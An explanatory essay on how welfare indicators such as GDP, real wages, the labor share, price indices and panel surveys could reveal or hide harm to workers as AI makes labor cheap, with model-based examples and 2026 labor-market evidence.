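# Which Welfare Indicators Would Reveal Harm During a Transition to Cheap AI Labor

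## What would count as harm, and what it means to detect it

A welfare indicator is a statistic that governments, researchers and journalists use to judge whether people's lives have improved or worsened. The best known is gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services an economy produces. Others measure wages, prices, household spending, how people use their time, and how satisfied they say they are with their lives. Artificial intelligence could move these statistics in opposite directions, because it can make some of the things people buy nearly free while lowering the pay of people who used to make them.

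Suppose a translator earned $4,000 a month before her agency began to use AI. She spent $3,600 of it on essentials, meaning goods that households cannot easily do without and that AI does little to make cheaper, such as housing, food and personal care. The other $400 paid for a tutor for her son, an accountant and some software. A year later she earns $3,500. AI now provides all three services for free, about as well as before, and she uses far more of them than she could ever have paid for. Her essentials still cost $3,600, so she is $100 short every month and behind on the rent. An indicator based on her pay would show a loss of one eighth, while one based on the services she uses would show a large gain, and both would be accurate.

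Barr (2026), a governor of the U.S. Federal Reserve, describes two scenarios for a whole economy in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*. In one, AI gives millions of people tutoring, coaching and writing help that once required wealth or an exceptional education. In the other, AI displaces workers and the returns go mainly to its owners. He presents these as roughly the best and worst cases, with many others in between, but the same person could both gain this help and lose a job to AI.

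"Cheap AI labor" means software, and perhaps in time the machines it controls, that does work people used to do for pay, at a cost per task well below a worker's wage. The money goes to whoever builds, owns or runs the software. Output can grow because the same work takes fewer resources, but pay can still fall for the people who used to do that work, because they now compete with cheaper AI. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, build a model economy in which pay falls for one kind of worker. The engineers who build AI gain faster than output grows, and workers whom AI neither replaces nor needs for its own production gain in step with output. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers the limiting case, where computers can do all economically valuable work and each worker's wage settles at the cost of the computing that could replace them.

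Growth in output is therefore weak evidence about welfare. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report commissioned by the UN Secretary-General, calls it "myopic" to judge AI by its contribution to GDP alone. Part of the difficulty is that statistics built on market transactions capture free digital services badly. The translator's $400 of monthly spending drops out of the statistics, although her son gets more tutoring than before. GDP can understate what AI gives people, and it can also grow while a whole occupation gets poorer.

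### Three kinds of harm

The clearest harm is material loss, which occurs when a household can no longer afford as good a set of goods as it could before. A fall in pay does not prove material loss. The test is whether current pay covers what last year's purchases would cost at this year's prices. If the translator's pay had fallen from $4,000 to $3,700, she could still have bought everything she bought the year before and had $100 left over, so she would have suffered no material loss. At $3,500, she is $100 short. She may still not be worse off, because she now has a great deal of tutoring and advice that she lacked before, and she might or might not value it more than the $100 of food or housing she has to give up. Cases like hers are hard to assess with price indices, spending surveys and experiments on free goods, because each method gives a different value for what people gained.

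People can lose security and bargaining power before they lose any money. In a paper for the OECD, the political scientist Hacker defines economic security by how far people are "vulnerable to hardship-causing economic losses". A person who becomes more vulnerable to such losses is less secure, even if her income stays the same. Another OECD paper, *How should one measure economic insecurity*, starts from perception and says people feel insecure when they see a serious danger ahead that they cannot insure against, avoid or ignore. Hacker's definition calls for data on savings, insurance and how often incomes fall sharply, while the other calls for data on what people fear. Someone who doesn't know that her job will disappear is insecure only by Hacker's definition. The second paper reports no consensus on the best measure and suggests separate scores for unemployment, illness, widowhood,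 disability and old age, which analysts would then combine.

Bargaining power is a worker's ability to win better terms, or refuse worse ones, because she could leave or strike, or would be hard to replace. AI can weaken it even if the employer never adopts the technology. An employer who could plausibly use software to do a translator's work has less reason to give her a raise.

The remaining harm is a loss of wellbeing, either a worse daily life or a lower judgment of one's life as a whole. Someone may lose a job, receive generous compensation and still miss the company, routine or standing that came with it. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP similarly writes that work gives people dignity and self-realization as well as money. Daily life and the judgment of life as a whole can also change in opposite directions. For example, a person with more free hours may have pleasanter afternoons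 but think her life is going worse.

An indicator can measure one of these harms accurately and give no information about the others. Suppose a clerk's pay keeps up with prices, but her permanent contract becomes a monthly one. Her real wage, which is pay divided by a price index, stays level. This correctly shows that her pay buys as much as before, but it doesn't show that her job is less secure.

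Broad sets of indicators can also fail to measure workers' bargaining power directly. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, including disposable income, unused labor, life satisfaction and loneliness. Under "security" it lists homicides and whether people feel safe walking alone after dark. It has no indicator for job security or for how much say workers have over their terms. A country using the dashboard would have to infer a loss of bargaining power from its later effects on income.

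### Four tests of an indicator

The most basic test of an indicator is whether it moves in the right direction. It gives false reassurance if it stays level or improves while a defined group becomes worse off, and a false alarm if it worsens when no group has become worse off.

In the competitive version of Jackson and Kanik's model, people build the AI, firms make no profit, and everyone who wants to work does. These assumptions imply that as AI improves, GDP and average pay rise, unemployment stays at zero, and the labor share, the part of an economy's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, stays at 100 percent. Meanwhile, the pay of workers whom AI can replace falls in absolute terms, and none of these four statistics would reveal that loss.

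In the other version of the model, one firm controls AI. The firm charges more and sells less, so fewer workers have to move and the pay of the replaceable ones falls by less. But the firm now earns a profit, which pushes the labor share below 100 percent. Ranking the two economies by labor share would therefore favor the competitive one, even though replaceable workers do worse there before any taxes or transfers. The competitive version leaves out capital owners and unemployment, so this comparison is not a forecast, but it does show that the labor share measures the income of workers as a whole.

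False alarms are harder to identify. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share at which wages peak depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If the actual labor share is above that point, further automation lowers the labor share and raises wages. The falling share would then be a false alarm for the average worker, but not necessarily for everyone, because the average wage can rise while pay in some occupations falls. A clearer false alarm would be a fall in total earnings that leaves nobody worse off, because people choose to work fewer hours when they no longer need to pay for tutors and accountants.

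Both definitions depend on what counts as a group. Some household loses out every year, so if each household were its own group, there would always be harm and no alarm could be false.

Another test is whether an indicator shows who lost. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP wants countries to break their figures down by region, age, sex, income, migration status, ethnicity and disability, among other traits. Occupation is not on its list, although in the model economy above, people's work determines whether they win or lose. Estimates for smaller groups are also less precise. In a survey of 10,000 workers of whom one in a hundred translates for a living, the figure for translators rests on 100 people. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so if pay varies as much among translators as among everybody else, their margin is about ten times as wide as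 the full sample's. A pay cut of a few percent could go undetected.

Detecting harm quickly matters because help that arrives late is worth less. Many countries publish GDP every quarter, but the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP puts the average delay for several indicators on its dashboard at two to four years, and it asks for at least annual figures. Harm can also take time to show up in an indicator, since pay often changes once a year, when contracts come up, and a family may live on savings for months before it cuts back on food. Answers to a survey asking people whether they fear for their jobs might change much sooner, but they might also change with the news.

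The hardest part of detecting harm is tracing a change to AI. Wages in an occupation may fall because of a recession, foreign competition or a change in the law, and nobody can observe what pay would have been without AI. *GAGI* (2026), a paper that adjusts GDP per person for inequality and inflation, notes that an overlap in time with rapid AI adoption does not by itself establish a cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to deliberate policy decisions that shifted power towards employers, and holds that technology has had little to do with it. If that is right, the same software would do much less damage to workers who could bargain, and AI and policy could both contribute to the same wage cut, with AI setting it off and weak bargaining power making it possible.

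Researchers usually look for AI's part by comparing occupations by AI exposure, a score for how far AI could do or assist an occupation's tasks. If pay falls in the exposed occupations and holds steady elsewhere, AI is a more likely cause. But this comparison can understate the harm. Translators who leave for jobs in shops or care homes add to the supply of workers there and may hold down pay in those less exposed occupations. If so, the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations narrows because both groups are doing badly.

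### Averages, medians and the same people over time

Many headline statistics are averages. Suppose five people earn $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000, an average of $50,000. After AI arrives, they earn $25,000, $35,000, $50,000, $65,000 and $125,000. The average has risen by a fifth, to $60,000, mostly because of the top earner. *GAGI* makes this its central criticism of GDP as a monitor of automation, because the harm lies in the distribution, which an average hides. The median, the income of the person in the middle, is often recommended instead. Here it stays at $50,000, although the two poorest people have each lost $5,000.

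A measure of inequality would detect that change, but no summary of a single year's incomes can detect the next one. If a translator earning $60,000 and a technician earning $30,000 trade places, the translator's pay halves and the technician's doubles. The average, the median, the poverty rate and every measure of inequality stay the same, because the list of incomes is the same and only the people earning them have changed.

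Only a survey that returns to the same people, called a longitudinal or panel survey, can show her loss. The common alternative draws a fresh sample each time, which gives a good picture of the population each year but doesn't link one year's respondents to the next. IZA World of Labor's *Why do we need longitudinal survey data?* stresses that following individuals lets researchers connect a person's present to her past, and her work to her health, wealth and education. Following individuals also lets researchers distinguish a bad year from a lasting fall, which matters because defenders of the transition say its losses will be temporary.

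Comparing fresh samples of workers can also mislead when jobs disappear. If three employees earn $20, $30 and $40 an hour and the one earning $20 loses her job, the average wage among those still employed rises from $30 to $35, even though nobody got a raise.

Panels cost more than fresh samples, and people drop out of them, quite possibly the very people who lost a job and moved to a cheaper town. A panel that began before AI spread also contains nobody who left school afterwards, unless its managers keep adding new members. It could follow every translator in the country and still miss the young people whom no agency ever hired. Fresh samples include those young people, so detecting the different kinds of harm requires both designs.

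### The indicators

Wage statistics record what employers pay. Dividing wages by a price index, which is a weighted average of price changes, gives real wages, and dividing total wages by total income gives the labor share. These measures mainly provide evidence about material loss and, less directly, about bargaining power.

The price index is itself an indicator, because its weights determine how much cheap software can offset high rent. Household spending surveys provide budget shares, meaning the fraction of a household's spending that goes to one kind of good, and group consumption shares, such as the bottom 90 percent's share of a country's household spending.

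Free goods barely show up in spending data, so economists run choice experiments that offer people money to give one up for a stated time. The smallest payment a person would take is her willingness to accept (WTA). Researchers use the answers to estimate consumer surplus, which is a good's value to its user in money minus what she pays for it. GDP-B is a proposed extension of GDP that adds the consumer surplus from new and free goods.

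In a time diary, people write down what they did through one day, activity by activity. This can show whether their hours went to paid work, care, rest or a screen, which no money measure can. In wellbeing surveys, people directly report their life satisfaction, a rating of life as a whole that usually runs from 0 to 10, or their experienced wellbeing, which is how they feel moment by moment.

Combining several of these indicators into one index requires deciding how much income a year of health or a degree of inequality is worth. A dashboard avoids that choice, but when some indicators improve and others worsen, it doesn't show whether people are better or worse off overall. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP wanted a headline number alongside its dashboard but could not agree on one.

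## One small economy, read by several indicators

Welfare indicators differ most when output rises while many workers' pay falls. Two economic models explain how that could happen. They differ on who loses, for how long, and how pay is measured. The last difference matters a great deal in calculations.

### Why pay could fall while output grows

Restrepo describes an economy as a list of kinds of work that people or computers can do. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind, including physical and social work, with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output.

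Some of this is what he calls bottleneck work, such as feeding and sheltering people and producing energy. If the economy keeps growing and the amount of bottleneck work does not, the value of that work rises without limit. Suppose only people did one of these jobs. As computers produced more of everything else, the job would become so valuable that it would be worth using computers for it too. Computers therefore end up doing at least part of all bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people.

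From then on, a worker's pay equals the value of the computing power needed to replace her. If it takes 10 units of computing power to replace an hour of a translator's work, and one more unit adds $2 to output, she earns $20 an hour. Further growth comes from extra computing power and changes neither figure, so she still earns $20 when the economy is ten times as large. Some work, perhaps in hospitality or crafts, may never be worth automating, but the people who do it earn less than the computing power to replace them would cost, since otherwise firms would automate it. Restrepo also considers a version in which AI does research, so technology keeps improving. His equations imply that pay then grows too, though more slowly than output.

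In both versions the labor share tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the world's computers could reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run. Eight billion brains would together perform at most about 10²⁸.

A vanishing labor share does not make workers poorer on average. Restrepo proves that total pay never falls below its pre-automation level, so with a fixed workforce the average wage doesn't either. He imagines moving a small, representative group of workers into a zone without AI, where they would produce what such a group produced in the old economy. If that were more than they earn in the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so the group must earn at least as much as it would produce in the zone.

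The proof covers only total pay, so pay in a given occupation can still fall. If computing power is the scarce factor, total pay rises smoothly, but each group's pay dips for a while when firms automate some of its tasks. If the scarce factor is knowing how to automate, firms automate a task as soon as they learn how, and pay can drop suddenly. The fall is unavoidable when firms automate a group's last task, because the group loses the premium it earned for doing work no other worker or machine could do, and it has no other task to move to.

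The proof also starts from an economy with no computers. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain if the comparison started from today, when firms have already automated part of the work. Pay could fall far below its present level and still be higher than it was before computers. They point to evidence that wages have fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of people's jobs. They also worry that the owners of AI could become politically powerful enough that workers no longer receive what their work adds to output.

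Another difficulty is that workers in a zone without AI would need land and would have to compete for it with the AI economy. Restrepo accepts that his proof for wages fails in this case, but replies that the sum of wages and returns to land would still rise. Tenants could still be worse off, because they pay rent and don't collect any.

In Jackson and Kanik's model, some workers lose income long before computers can do everything. Employers can give certain tasks to either AI or a person, so they pay the person no more than the AI costs. As engineers get better at building AI, it becomes cheaper, and the pay of the people it can replace falls. The engineers gain because other employers have to match what AI producers pay them.

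One of the paper's illustrations has three groups of equal size and equal importance to production: workers AI can replace, the engineers who build it, and people such as nurses, who neither build it nor are replaced by it. The paper's formulas then imply that if AI's productivity doubles from the point where firms first find it worth using, output rises by 4 percent. Nurses' pay also rises by 4 percent, engineers' pay rises by 39 percent, and replaceable workers' pay falls by 31 percent.

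Retraining replaceable workers as engineers would help those who retrained, but it would not narrow this gap in pay, which depends only on how productive AI is and how firms make it. Replaceable workers' pay keeps falling unless they can also help to build AI. If they can, their pay stops falling once they have all left the tasks that AI took over, and then grows in line with output. Besides full employment, the model assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for the workers it replaces. It also leaves out new kinds of jobs, which Jackson and Kanik acknowledge could make a difference.

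The result can reverse when AI and labor are not perfect substitutes. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango 2026) models AI that takes over some tasks but makes workers more productive overall. In this model, better AI raises real wages unless firms can replace labor with AI much more easily than standard estimates suggest. The labor share has a separate threshold, so it can fall while real wages rise.

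### Ten households before and after

This example economy has ten households. Nine worker households earn $50,000 a year each, and one owner household earns $250,000 a year from its capital. Each spends its whole income, 80 percent on essentials and 20 percent on services that AI can supply, such as tutoring, accounting and translation. There are no taxes, benefits or savings.

After AI arrives, each worker household earns $40,000 and the owner earns $440,000. Essentials cost 5 percent more than before, and AI services cost 95 percent less at the same quality.

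The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. All nine workers are in the position of Jackson and Kanik's replaceable group. Essentials become more expensive even though labor becomes cheaper, which could happen if much of their price is rent on the owner's land or buildings.

| Indicator | Calculation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | $700,000 to $800,000 | up 14% |
| Labor share | 450/700 to 360/800 | from 64% to 45% |
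| Price index, fixed basket | 0.8 × 1.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.85 | down 15% |
| Real output | 1.143 ÷ 0.85 = 1.34 | up 34% |
| Real wage, fixed basket | 0.80 ÷ 0.85 = 0.941 | down 5.9% |
| Wage divided by the price of essentials | 0.80 ÷ 1.05 = 0.762 | down 24% |
| Real wage if people keep spending a fifth of their income on AI services | 0.80 ÷ 0.571 = 1.40 | up 40% |

Total income and real output both rise, because the owner gains $190,000 while the nine workers together lose $90,000. Neither figure shows that split, so both are misleading if the workers are worse off.

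The labor share falls steeply here, along with workers' real pay. But it could also fall without anyone losing anything. Suppose the workers had each kept their $50,000 and the owner had earned $350,000. Total income would again be $800,000, and the labor share would drop from 64 to 56 percent. With prices 15 percent lower, though, each worker could buy about 18 percent more than before.

The three wage figures start from the same 20 percent pay cut and differ only in how they adjust for prices. The fixed-basket figure uses what last year's purchases would cost now. A worker household used to buy $40,000 of essentials and $10,000 of services. Those essentials now cost $42,000 and those services $500, for a total of $42,500, which is $2,500 more than the household now earns. Like the translator in the previous section, the household may or may not have suffered a material loss.

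Dividing pay by the price of essentials alone gives a much larger loss, 24 percent. That figure is right for a household that never bought tutoring or accounting, and so gained nothing when they became cheap. It overstates the loss for the workers in the example because it leaves out the $9,500 they save on services they used to pay for.

The 40 percent gain comes from assuming that households keep spending a fifth of their income on AI services. At the new prices, the $8,000 a worker household spends on these services buys 16 times as much as before, while the $32,000 it spends on essentials buys 24 percent less. This is a 40 percent gain only if 16 times as much tutoring, accounting and translation more than makes up for losing almost a quarter of the household's housing, food and care.

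### How far cheap services can stand in for essentials

Economists express this kind of belief as an elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). When one good becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, people buy about σ percent more of it relative to the other. If σ is zero, they buy the two goods in fixed proportions whatever the prices, and if σ is one, they keep spending the same share of their income on each. In the example, AI services become 21 times cheaper relative to essentials, so if σ is constant, the ratio of AI services to essentials that people buy rises by a factor of 21^σ.

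The elasticity here measures how easily households can replace essentials with AI services, which affects what their earnings are worth to them. The elasticity in Yango's model measures how easily firms can replace workers with AI, which affects how much people earn.

Greenlees (2010), in *Improving the Preliminary Values of the Chained CPI-U*, gives the price index that follows from a constant elasticity:

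P = (Σ s × r^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

Here s is each good's budget share before the change, r is its new price divided by its old price, and Σ means adding up over all goods. For the ten households this becomes

P = (0.8 × 1.05^(1−σ) + 0.2 × 0.05^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at zero, the exponents are all one and the formula gives the fixed basket's 0.85. At exactly one, the formula would divide by zero, but as σ approaches one, the index approaches 1.05^0.8 × 0.05^0.2, which is 0.571. Because pay has fallen to 80 percent of its old level, a worker breaks even when P equals 0.80, which happens at an elasticity of about 0.28. To check, 1.05^0.72 is 1.0358 and 0.05^0.72 is 0.1157. Multiplying by the budget shares gives 0.8286 and 0.0231, and raising their sum, 0.8517, to the power 1/0.72 gives 0.8002.

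| Elasticity | Price index | Real wage | AI services bought, compared with before | Essentials bought | Budget share of AI services afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | down 5.9% | 0.94 times | down 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.28 | 0.80 | unchanged | 2.2 times | down 7.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | up 11% | 5.5 times | down 11% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 0.57 | up 40% | 16 times | down 24% | 20% |

The larger the gain in the real wage, the fewer essentials the household buys. A statistician who assumes a high elasticity will record a big improvement in the case where families cut back most on housing and food. These results are consistent if families freely choose the trade. But a family can't easily give up a tenth of its apartment, and it may fall behind on the rent while it decides what to do.

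The last column allows a rough check of the assumption against the facts. In the model, workers would lose if AI services fell to 2 percent of their spending after such a price change, and gain if the share settled at 7 percent. Because these shares are only a few percentage points apart, spending surveys would have to measure them quite precisely. The surveys would also miss free services.

Making AI even cheaper would not necessarily prevent the loss. If AI services were free, the old essentials would still cost $42,000 and the worker would still earn $40,000. With an elasticity of zero, the loss would shrink only from 5.9 to 4.8 percent. The break-even elasticity would fall from 0.28 to about 0.18, so workers would still need to accept some extra AI services in place of essentials to avoid a loss.

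### Which elasticity is realistic?

Greenlees estimated how much American households shifted their spending between 211 categories of goods in 38 areas when relative prices changed. For each pair of adjacent years from 1999 to 2006, his estimate lies between 0.52 and 0.66. It then jumps to 0.98 for 2006–2007, for which he found no explanation, and drops to 0.19 for 2007–2008. In the ten-household economy, 0.98 would mean a 38 percent rise in the real wage and 0.19 would mean a 2 percent fall.

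Klick (2018), in *Improving initial estimates of the Chained Consumer Price Index*, explains why the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics chose an elasticity of 0.6 for its early estimates of that index. At that value, the workers in the example gain 11 percent. They would lose at an elasticity of zero, which the Bureau's headline index assumes within each two-year period.

But 0.6 is an average over all kinds of goods. Klick notes that people may substitute between gasoline and public transportation to a very different degree than between coffee and tea, and that estimating a separate elasticity for each pair of items would mean more than 20,000 pairs in every area. The elasticity that matters here is between essentials and AI services. People probably find it harder to replace housing with tutoring than to make most other switches, so this elasticity is probably below 0.6. These estimates don't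 show whether it is also below 0.28.

The estimates also come from ordinary price changes. When the price of one item in one area fell by more than 99 percent, Greenlees treated it as unchanged so that it would not distort his results. In one of his tests, Klick capped price declines at 90 percent. These choices are sensible for a general index, but they mean that the estimates give little guidance about a whole class of services becoming 95 percent cheaper.

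The formula assumes a constant elasticity, so it may overstate the gain when consumption rises this much. Thompson and colleagues mention satiation, the point where more of a good adds no benefit. A child can use only so many hours of tutoring, and a family that files one tax return a year has little use for 16 times as much accounting. If the first few extra hours are worth a lot and the rest almost nothing, the elasticity starts high and then falls.

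They also object that constant returns describe consumption poorly, because people shift their spending towards things like health care, entertainment and education as they grow richer. The ten-household economy has the same weakness, since workers and the owner begin with identical budget shares despite very different incomes. A household whose pay has just fallen will probably spend a larger share of it on rent and food than the formula allows. It would then benefit less from cheap services and be closer to the 24 percent loss.

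Thompson and colleagues point out that Restrepo's production function combines how work becomes goods with how goods become welfare for consumers. The average wages in his result are therefore in units of welfare, like the 40 percent gain, and a worker who gains in his sense might still be able to afford less housing than before. Jackson and Kanik's model has only one final good, which contains whatever AI helped to make. A replaceable worker in that model can buy less of it, so no choice of price index would turn her loss into a gain.

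### When the indicators would agree

The indicators diverge so much here because AI services become almost free. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that workers should hope for AI that is far better than they are at the tasks it takes over, because AI that is only slightly better would take their jobs without making anything much cheaper. In this example, if AI services fell in price by only 20 percent, the fixed basket would cost the same as before and the real wage would fall by 20 percent, or by 19.6 percent with an elasticity of one. The choice of elasticity would hardly matter, and every wage measure would show a large loss.

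AI Frontiers also relies on workers moving to whatever AI still does badly. A pound of corn sells for about 10 cents at the farm, but a pound of corn chips costs around $4, and most of the difference pays for transport, processing and retail, which still need people. As machines make some things nearly free, spending shifts to the remaining human work, and wages there rise. This can't happen in the ten-household economy, where pay falls for all nine workers by assumption. If those workers produced the essentials and received the 5 percent price increase, their pay could rise instead. Whether pay rises or falls depends on how the price of essentials is split between labor and land, and on whether displaced workers can get the jobs.

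Measured by the fixed basket, the nine workers are short by $22,500 in total, about 12 percent of what the owner gained. A transfer of that size from the owner would let every worker buy last year's basket and still leave the owner much richer than before. It would not change total income, the labor share or any of the wage figures in the first table. To tell whether workers had suffered a material loss, an analyst would need data on household income after taxes and transfers, which wage statistics leave out.

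The example also assumes that all workers are affected equally, which Jackson and Kanik's model gives good reason to doubt. Suppose six of the nine end up with $25,000 and the other three with $70,000. Workers still earn $360,000 in total, so total income, the labor share and the average real wage are the same as if each earned $40,000. But the six have lost half their original pay. Their real wage falls by 41 percent with the fixed basket, and by about 12 percent even if they value cheap services as highly as an elasticity of one implies.

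## Wages, jobs and the labor share

The wage figures for the ten-household economy cover all nine workers because all nine keep their jobs after AI arrives. Suppose instead that three lose their jobs and the other six earn $60,000 each. Workers still earn $360,000 in total, so total income and the labor share match the earlier table. But the average wage among people with jobs rises from $50,000 to $60,000, and the average real wage, measured with the fixed basket, rises by 41 percent, even though a third of the workers have no income.

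### Who is missing from wage averages

Wage data come from employers, households or administrative records. In an employer survey, firms report total payroll and paid hours, and a statistical agency divides payroll by hours to get average hourly earnings. This is quick and covers many workers, but it leaves out the self-employed and doesn't show which workers earned what. In a household survey, interviewers ask people what they usually earn, along with their age, education and occupation. Agencies can then calculate wages for separate groups, but the samples are smaller and people misremember their pay. Administrative records, such as tax filings or the files of payroll companies, are large and accurate but leave out workers who don't appear in them.

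All of these sources leave out people who earn nothing, which is why the average for the three employees on $20, $30 and $40 an hour rose when the lowest-paid one lost her job. The same effect can hide a pay cut for everyone else. If the two who remain also take a 10 percent cut, to $27 and $36, the average is $31.50, still 5 percent above the original $30. Comparing only the two who kept their jobs gives their correct loss of 10 percent. Counting the third employee at zero gives an average of $21, a fall of 30 percent.

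Agencies can reduce the distortion by measuring pay for the same mix of jobs every quarter, as the U.S. Employment Cost Index does. In the example, such an index would fall by about 10 percent, because the lowest-paid job would keep its weight after the employer cut it. But it would not measure how many people hold those jobs.

### Jobs that nobody got

When a firm stops hiring graduates but lays nobody off, the harm doesn't appear in layoff figures or in the pay of its staff. Researchers can only estimate how many people it would otherwise have hired. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report such an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a retraining nonprofit. The U.S. had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in November 2026. It would have had about 33.4 million, 1.5 million more, if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. White-collar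 employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

The estimate depends on the assumed growth of white-collar employment. If that growth were a quarter of a percentage point slower each year after 2019, the 2026 benchmark would be about 0.6 million jobs lower, and more than a third of the gap would disappear. The gap also doesn't measure how many people are out of work, since someone who would have become an analyst may now work in a clinic.

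The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that the decline in office sectors such as finance and information began long before AI threatened jobs on a wide scale. RAISE US also has partners with a stake in the subject, which include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Boak's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). However, AI companies have no obvious reason to want a report that blames AI for missing jobs.

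Low unemployment offers little reassurance, because it can coincide with large job losses in one sector. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) compares the pressure on white-collar jobs with the decline in American manufacturing, which had 3 million (18 percent) fewer jobs in 2006 than in 2000, although unemployment averaged 4.6 percent in 2006.

### The payroll evidence on young workers

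The most detailed evidence that AI is involved comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million U.S. workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, follow the same ADP client firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure and track employment in each from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

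The study finds no widespread job loss. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the most exposed groups is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in data up to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

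Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9 percent, so the 19 percent gap does not mean that 19 percent of these young people are out of work. A graduate who becomes a cook because no firm will hire her as a customer service agent lowers employment in an exposed occupation and raises it in a less exposed one, and both changes widen the gap.

As in the white-collar estimate, the gap comes from hiring. The separation rate, which covers both quits and layoffs, fell at least as much for young workers in exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed. The employment declines are concentrated where people use AI to do a task for them. Using data on how people use Anthropic's Claude models, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that a one-standard-deviation increase in this kind of use goes with about 10 percent less employment growth for the youngest workers. They find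 no such decline where people mostly use AI to assist their own work.

Other researchers dispute the cause. Using job postings and online professional profiles, Lambert and Schindler (2026) find that the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring shrinks a great deal once they account for remote work. It shrinks much less in the payroll data. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, or 15 points after adjusting for remote work. Some of the disagreement may arise because Lambert and Schindler define junior workers by the seniority of the job and the payroll study by age.

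Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) point to the rise in interest rates in 2022. Adjusting for that rise leaves the 18 points almost unchanged, but the adjustment uses data from before 2020, which mostly reflect how interest rates affect goods production rather than office work.

Frank and colleagues (2026) find that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. In the payroll data, the decline also began earlier. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell back. By late 2022, relative employment had returned to its 2018–2019 level. The fall should have stopped there if it were only a pandemic boom unwinding, but relative employment has since dropped about 17 points further.

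Education is a more serious problem. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the estimate, from 18 points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Education might be a separate cause, for instance because pandemic schooling left graduates less prepared. It might also be part of how AI harms workers, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. In that case, the adjustment would remove part of AI's effect from the estimate.

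National surveys also show a much smaller gap than the payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap is 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a range from a loss of 5.5 to a gain of 1.1, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to recent changes in how the survey weights its answers. They describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. The fall in hiring of young workers at the firms in the payroll data looks solid, but AI could account for most of it or only a small fraction.

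Entry-level jobs may also have changed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'*, reports the consultancy PwC's finding that employers now ask for more in entry-level roles than young applicants can offer. These jobs still count as entry-level in employment data. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, describes data in which some recent graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as hard as in a major recession.

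### What happened to pay

In the payroll study, real base salaries followed much the same path in exposed and less exposed occupations. A workforce with fewer beginners has a higher average salary, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether the drop in young hires had distorted the comparison. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young new hires had no clear relationship with exposure. However, firms that hire fewer people may pick stronger candidates, so starting pay could hold steady even if the same person would now be offered less.

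The salary data leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and stock, which matter most in highly paid exposed occupations. A software firm could halve its bonuses without changing these data.

Rising prices have recently made it hard for pay to keep up nationwide. Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 5.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026, or about 1.3 percent in three months, according to estimates the Bureau of Economic Analysis published in August. Any worker whose pay rose by less than that over the quarter could buy less at the end of it than at the start. The labor share can be used to estimate roughly how workers did as a group.

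### The labor share in 2026

The U.S. labor share fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *حصة العاملين الأمريكيين من الدخل تهبط إلى أدنى مستوى منذ 1947* gives 53.6 percent for the previous quarter and an average of about 55.6 percent for the decade so far.

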